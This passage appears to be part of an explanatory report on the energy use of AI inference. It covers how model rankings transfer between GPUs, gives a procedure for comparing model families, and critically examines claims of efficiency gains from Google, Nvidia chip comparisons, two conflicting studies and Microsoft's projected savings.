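
share = arccos(2 sin(πρ/6)) ÷ π

For tokens it gives 20–25%, close to the measured share. For active parameters it gives 32–41%, and guessing would give 50%.

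Parameter count predicts energy per task poorly because it contains no information about output length. A model has the same number of parameters whether thinking is on or off, but turning thinking on multiplied the energy by 3.7 on average. Parameter counts are more useful for predicting energy per token under fixed conditions. When Yang and Armour served one request at a time on the eight H100s, energy per token rose steadily from 9.8 J at 12 billion active parameters to 33 J at 70 billion, though more slowly than the parameter count.

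### Why rankings carry over between machines

The team ran the models in its middle group on four platforms with 96 gigabytes of memory available to the models. The energy changed a great deal, but the order of the models hardly did. Relative to the RTX PRO 6000, these were the results:

| Platform | GPU energy for the same work | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GB10 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.99 |
| GH200 | 0.61–0.77 | 0.99 |
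| Two RTX A6000s | 1.9–2.2 | 0.99 |

The ranges show the effect of number format. The frontier also had the same members on every platform, apart from at most one.

Rankings are stable because a slower chip is slower for nearly every model. A model has to do the same arithmetic and move the same parameters and caches on any machine. This work takes longer on an older card such as the A6000, so each model's energy rises by a similar factor. Within one row of the table, that factor varies by no more than about 1.3, while the models' energy use can differ by a factor of 27, so only models that were already close can change rank.

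The result depends on every model fitting in memory, the server always being busy, and latency not being limited, as was the case on all four machines. When one of these conditions fails, the hardware affects some models more than others. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, gained a great deal from a second H100, while a smaller model would have gained nothing. A tester can therefore apply a ranking from one machine to another with as much memory and a similar load, but has to measure the energy again.

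### A procedure for comparing two or more families

1. Collect a few hundred real tasks with a reliable way to check the answers, and decide how often a model has to be right.
2. List the candidates as configurations. Each reasoning setting and each number format the developer publishes gets its own entry, with the sampling settings the developer recommends.
3. Choose one machine with enough memory for every candidate to run a full batch, or find the best number of GPUs for each. Use one serving engine, and leave out any model that the engine can't run properly.
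4. Give every model the same text and let it stop by itself. Set the output cap that the service will use and record how many answers reach it.
5. Run the load and the latency limit expected in service. Measure energy over the same period for all candidates, and count the equipment around the GPU if some models are much slower than others.
6. Plot score against energy per response and drop every configuration that another one beats on both. Of those that are right often enough, take the one with the lowest energy per correct answer, or per completed task for agents.
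7. Repeat the runs before trusting a small difference. In Yang and Armour's data, the energy of the same benchmark typically varied by 7% between attempts, and the average score had a standard error of about 0.8 points, so two models within 10% on energy and a point on score are effectively tied.

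## Checking claims that models are becoming more efficient

Developers often claim that a new model is several times more efficient than last year's. Such a claim depends on two measurements made at different times. Readers can test it by checking whether the unit, measurement boundary, workload, answer quality, latency and hardware stayed the same, and whether each figure is a mean, a median or a best case.

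### How much can change without a better model

A change in conditions can look like a large improvement even when the model's parameters stay the same. These factors come from comparisons in earlier sections:

| Change between the two figures | Apparent fall in energy |
|---|---|
| From the whole facility to the active accelerators | 1.7 times |
| From science problems with thinking to conversation without it (Qwen3-32B, per response) | 23 times |
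| From thinking on to thinking off (average of 44 pairs) | 3.7 times |
| From one request at a time to saturated serving (average, per token) | 6.6 times |
| From BF16 to FP8 (average) | 1.37 times |
| From the mean to the median (simulated chat queries) | 1.8 times |

Suppose a company measured a model last year while it handled one request at a time, in BF16 and with thinking on. This year it measures the same model on the same chips, but on a busy server, in FP8 and with thinking off. If Yang and Armour's averages apply and can be multiplied, energy per answer falls by a factor of 6.6 × 1.37 × 3.7, or about 33.

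Batching and FP8 save energy, and the company can fairly claim those savings. But it can make each change only once, so the figure of 33 wouldn't predict next year's improvement. Turning thinking off may also have made the answers worse.

### Google's 33-fold fall in a year

Elsworth and colleagues report that the median text prompt to Gemini used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than in May 2024. They attribute a factor of 23 to better models and a factor of 1.4 to better use of the machines. Together these give a factor of 32, nearly the whole reduction, so newer chips and better cooling, which the paper also lists as likely causes, either contributed little that year or are already included in the factor of 23.

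The paper doesn't break down the factor of 23 any further. It lists mixture-of-experts designs, narrower number formats, speculative decoding and distillation, which Google used to make smaller models such as Gemini Flash. Most of these reduce the energy needed to run a given model, but distillation replaces the model with a smaller one. Smaller models can also run in larger batches at the same latency, so the paper may count some of the gain from batching as a model improvement.

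Both figures use the same unit and boundary, since they measure energy per prompt with Google's full method, which includes idle machines and cooling. The workloads are harder to compare, because Google gives no prompt or answer lengths for either month. If people sent simpler requests in 2025, or the assistant gave shorter answers, that would also have lowered energy per prompt.

Google's use of a median could matter even more, because the median can jump when traffic moves between models. In a hypothetical example, one model uses 8 Wh per prompt and another uses 0.25 Wh, and the larger model's share of prompts falls from 60% in the first year to 40% in the second. The median would fall 32-fold, from 8 to 0.25 Wh, although neither model had changed. The mean would fall by only about a third, from 4.9 to 3.35 Wh.

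Google's actual mix isn't public, but a shift towards its small distilled models could have had this kind of effect. Elsworth and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to find a measure that stays comparable while models and users' habits change so quickly. The median describes a typical prompt well but is a poor measure of how much energy the whole service saved.

Google's starting point also looks high. A 33-fold fall to 0.24 Wh means that the median prompt used about 7.9 Wh in 2024, more than twice even the outdated estimate of 3 Wh for ChatGPT. Probably either Google's service was much less efficient in 2024 than a well-run one, or its median prompt involved more work than a single short answer. A company that already used 0.3 Wh per prompt in 2024 would have had to reach 0.009 Wh to match Google's 33-fold reduction.

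Google also reports a 44-fold fall in emissions per prompt, but this does not measure efficiency, because part of the fall comes from lower emissions per kilowatt-hour. Google's figure for those emissions fell from 135 to 94 grams of CO₂ after subtracting the clean energy it buys, but only from 366 to 345 grams without that subtraction.

Outsiders can't check which models handled the prompts behind the two medians, what share each model handled, or whether the answers got better or worse. If the answers got better, energy per useful answer fell by more than 33-fold. Google could settle much of this by publishing the mean for both months and by running one fixed set of prompts, with scored answers, on the old and new systems. As it stands, the claim is good evidence that a typical Gemini prompt now takes much less energy, but weak evidence of how fast models of a given ability are becoming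 more efficient.

### What a new chip saves

Chips are easier to compare fairly, because a tester can run the same model on both. Chung and colleagues did this for Nvidia's B200 and the older H100 at equal inter-token latency, and their median saving of 35% in energy per token is equivalent to a factor of about 1.5. But the results ranged from 82% less energy on the B200 to 53% more:

| Model and task | Latency limit | Energy per token on B200 relative to H100 |
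|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, science problems with thinking | 100 ms | 82% less |
| Gemma 3 12B, conversation | 100 ms | 43% less |
| Qwen3-32B, conversation | 100 ms | 34% less |
| Qwen3-8B, conversation | 100 ms | 14% less |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B in FP8, thinking off | 50 ms | 49% more |

The B200's extra memory probably explains much of the 82%. The large Qwen model's parameters take up about 470 gigabytes, which leaves a server with eight H100s little memory for the KV caches of long answers. The 8B model has plenty of room on either chip and gains much less. In the last row, eight H100s could handle 192 requests within the tight limit, while two B200s could handle only 64.

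The worst result for the B200 is uncertain because the paper gives two incompatible figures. Its range ends at the B200 using 53% more energy than the H100s. But in its example of Qwen3-30B-A3B at the 50-millisecond limit, the H100s use 53% less, which would mean the B200 uses 113% more (1 ÷ 0.47 = 2.13). Any claim that switches between "more" and "less" is worth checking for this mistake, which is easy to make when converting percentages.

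The rest of the server can also limit how much energy a new chip saves. If the GPU often waits for the CPU or the network, a faster GPU spends a larger share of its time idle while still drawing static power. Chung and colleagues warn that an upgrade could then save little energy or even increase energy use.

Headline figures for chips tend to be much larger than 1.5. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* reports that in version 5.0 of MLPerf's inference tests, from 2025, the B200 generated up to 2.8–3.4 times as many tokens per second per GPU as the H100. Those figures compare speed, and the B200 also has a higher rated maximum power, at 1,000 watts against 700 for the H100. If both chips ran at those limits, energy per token would fall by a factor of 2.0–2.4.

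The same source cites an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that the newer chips do 47–82% more arithmetic per watt in the same number format. That would reduce the energy for a fixed amount of arithmetic by a factor of 1.5–1.8, close to the measured median. The headline figure is higher because it is a measure of speed and comes from one very large model, Llama 3.1 405B. Someone who runs an 8B model should expect a much smaller saving.

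Elsworth and colleagues describe Google's Ironwood chip as 30 times more energy-efficient than the company's first publicly available TPU. Google first offered the older chip to customers in 2018, so the gain averages about 1.6-fold a year over seven years. The comparison isn't tied to a specific model, workload or latency, and it probably refers to arithmetic per watt, so it can't be converted into a saving per answer.

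### Two studies that seem to disagree

Two studies reach apparently opposite conclusions about whether open models are becoming more efficient:

| | Saad-Falcon and colleagues | Yang and Armour |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2023 to 2025 | July 2024 to August 2026, with few releases before mid-2025 |
| Models compared | The best local model of each year | All configurations tested, plus 30 pairs of successive models of matched size |
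| Chips | A different one each year | The same within each comparison |
| Load | One request at a time | Saturated |
| Measure | Accuracy per watt and per joule | Energy per point of benchmark score |
| Result | 5.3 times better per watt, 18 times per joule | No detectable trend; median change of 0.97 times between successive models |

Saad-Falcon and colleagues compared three pairings of a model and a machine. For 2023 they used Mixtral 8x7B on a Quadro RTX 6000, a workstation card, which answered 23.2% of the queries correctly. For 2024 they used Llama 3.1 8B on the newer RTX 6000 Ada (48.7%), and for 2025 gpt-oss-120b on an Apple M4 Max (71.3%). They attribute the 5.3-fold gain per watt to a factor of 3.1 from models and 1.7 from chips. For the 18-fold gain per joule, the factor from models is still 3.1, but the factor from chips rises to 5.9 because the newer machines also answer faster.

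The division between models and chips is uncertain. The factor of 3.1 for models is the ratio of the two accuracies, 71.3 ÷ 23.2, and the rest is attributed to the chips. But gpt-oss-120b uses about 5 billion parameters for each token and Mixtral about 13 billion, so the newer model should need less energy per token on any machine. Some of the factor of 5.9 attributed to the chips is therefore due to the model. Running both models on both machines would separate the two effects.

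The measurement boundary also changed. On the Nvidia cards, the sensor covers the whole board, including its memory, while the Apple reading covers only the GPU part of the chip. On Nvidia's GB10, leaving out the memory and the rest of the package made the machine look considerably more efficient than it was, and the Apple reading could have the same effect. The period of the 18-fold gain isn't entirely clear either. The main text pairs it with the two-year gain per watt, but a chart caption gives the period as 16 months.

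Yang and Armour held the chip fixed by fitting a separate trend to each of their three reference machines. Energy per score point changed by factors of 1.18, 1.77 and 1.07 a year, where a factor above 1 means that newer models used more energy. None of these factors differs reliably from 1. Energy per score point also varied 27- to 114-fold among the models on a single machine. With that much scatter and only about two years of releases, the study could easily miss a moderate improvement. Yang and Armour also advise caution because their models aren't a random sample.

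The studies' results differ partly because some figures describe the best models and others describe typical ones. In Yang and Armour's data, the best energy per score point improved by factors of 32, 12 and 5 on the three machines, relative to the oldest configurations, with records dating from between April 2025 and April 2026. Saad-Falcon and colleagues picked the best local model of each year, so their result should be closer to these records than to the average release. A buyer looking for the most efficient model can therefore gain a lot even if the average new model is no better than the average old one.

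The starting score also affects the measured gain in efficiency. A model that improves from 23% to 71% triples its accuracy, but one that starts at 75% can improve by at most a third. In Yang and Armour's matched pairs, new models without thinking scored 7.6 points higher than their predecessors for about the same energy. If the older model scored 70, this gain would lower energy per score point by only 10%, although the newer model may solve problems its predecessor could not. The 2023 score may also be unusually low. Saad-Falcon and colleagues list Mixtral without the "Instruct" label they give Llama, which may mean they tested a version without instruction tuning. Such a version would do badly on chat queries.

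Reasoning works against these efficiency gains. In the matched pairs with thinking on, the newer models used 6% less energy but scored 1.3 points lower, perhaps because of the limits on output length. Across all releases, scores without thinking rose 22–29% a year, while energy use with thinking on rose at least as fast on the two single-GPU machines. Developers seem to have used some of their efficiency gains to produce longer answers.

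Comparing only models of the same size also misses one of the main ways to save energy. Suppose this year's 8B model performs as well as last year's 30B model, and energy use at each size has not changed. The comparison would show no saving, but a user who switches from the old 30B model to the new 8B model could cut energy use severalfold at the same quality.

The two studies suggest that the efficiency of the best available combination of model and chip improved quickly between 2023 and 2025, but that replacing a model with its successor of the same size usually improved the answers without reducing energy use. Neither study supports assuming a fixed yearly efficiency gain for a model that a company already runs.

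### What Microsoft's projected savings rest on

The Microsoft study projects that energy per query could fall a further 8- to 20-fold. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* bases this on improvements that are already in use somewhere or close to it, and that the team expects large services to adopt within the next generation of hardware or models. The team took a range of savings for each area from published work and then chose values within it for two combined scenarios:

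| Area | Range | Median energy per query if only this area improves | Cautious scenario | Optimistic scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 1.5–10 | 0.08 Wh | 2.5 | 4 |
| Serving software and routing | 1.5–5 | 0.11 Wh | 2 | 2.5 |
| Chips and data centres | 1.5–2.5 | 0.16 Wh | 1.5 | 2 |
| All three multiplied | | | 7.5 | 20 |

The present median is 0.31 Wh, and the optimistic scenario would reduce it to about 0.016 Wh. Nobody has measured a system with all these improvements in place. The team allows for overlap between them by choosing values well below the top of each range. The top values would multiply to 125.

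Even so, the combined savings may be smaller than multiplying them suggests. Many of the sources report higher throughput or lower cost instead of lower energy. For example, handling prefill and decode on separate machines raised throughput by a factor of 1.4 to 2.3, and speculative decoding raised it by a factor of 2 to 3. A faster server often draws more power, in which case energy per token falls by a smaller factor than throughput rises. The baseline in the study is also a server that is already busy, and speculative decoding can increase energy use when a server handles many requests at once. Fernandez and colleagues found a 26% increase at a batch size of 128.

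The largest factor, the one for models, depends on smaller models keeping the quality of larger ones. The study estimates that distillation saves 5 to 10 times and cites Google's paper, but the breakdown in that paper gives no separate figure for distillation. The study also describes its estimate of 8 to 20 times as consistent with the 33-fold fall in Google's paper. This agreement is weak support because Google's figure went into the estimate and has all the uncertainties described above.

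The factor for chips has better support. Chung and colleagues' median of 1.5 matches the cautious scenario, and large models that are short of memory can gain more than the optimistic scenario assumes. The projection as a whole is a reasonable list of where savings could come from, but a planner shouldn't use a factor of 8 or 20 as the expected improvement for a particular service.

### Energy per query and total demand

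Lower energy per query doesn't ensure lower total use, because people may send more queries or ask for longer answers. In the Microsoft team's scenarios, a billion ordinary queries a day now use 0.73 GWh. If efficiency improved by a factor of 1.5 to 3 and a tenth of the queries became long reasoning ones, the total would rise to 0.8 GWh.

The team expects efficiency to moderate the growth and points out that earlier forecasts were often far too high. According to one 1999 forecast, the internet would use half of the US electricity supply by 2010, but data centres' share peaked at around 2%.

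*Google’s exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat* (Joshi, 2026) reports that Google's total electricity use rose from 31 TWh in 2024 to 43 TWh in 2025, the largest increase in its history, and attributes the rise to generative AI. The total also covers search, video, cloud customers and model training, so it can't show how much Gemini's prompts contributed. But the total rose by more than a third over a period that overlaps with the 33-fold fall in energy per median prompt.
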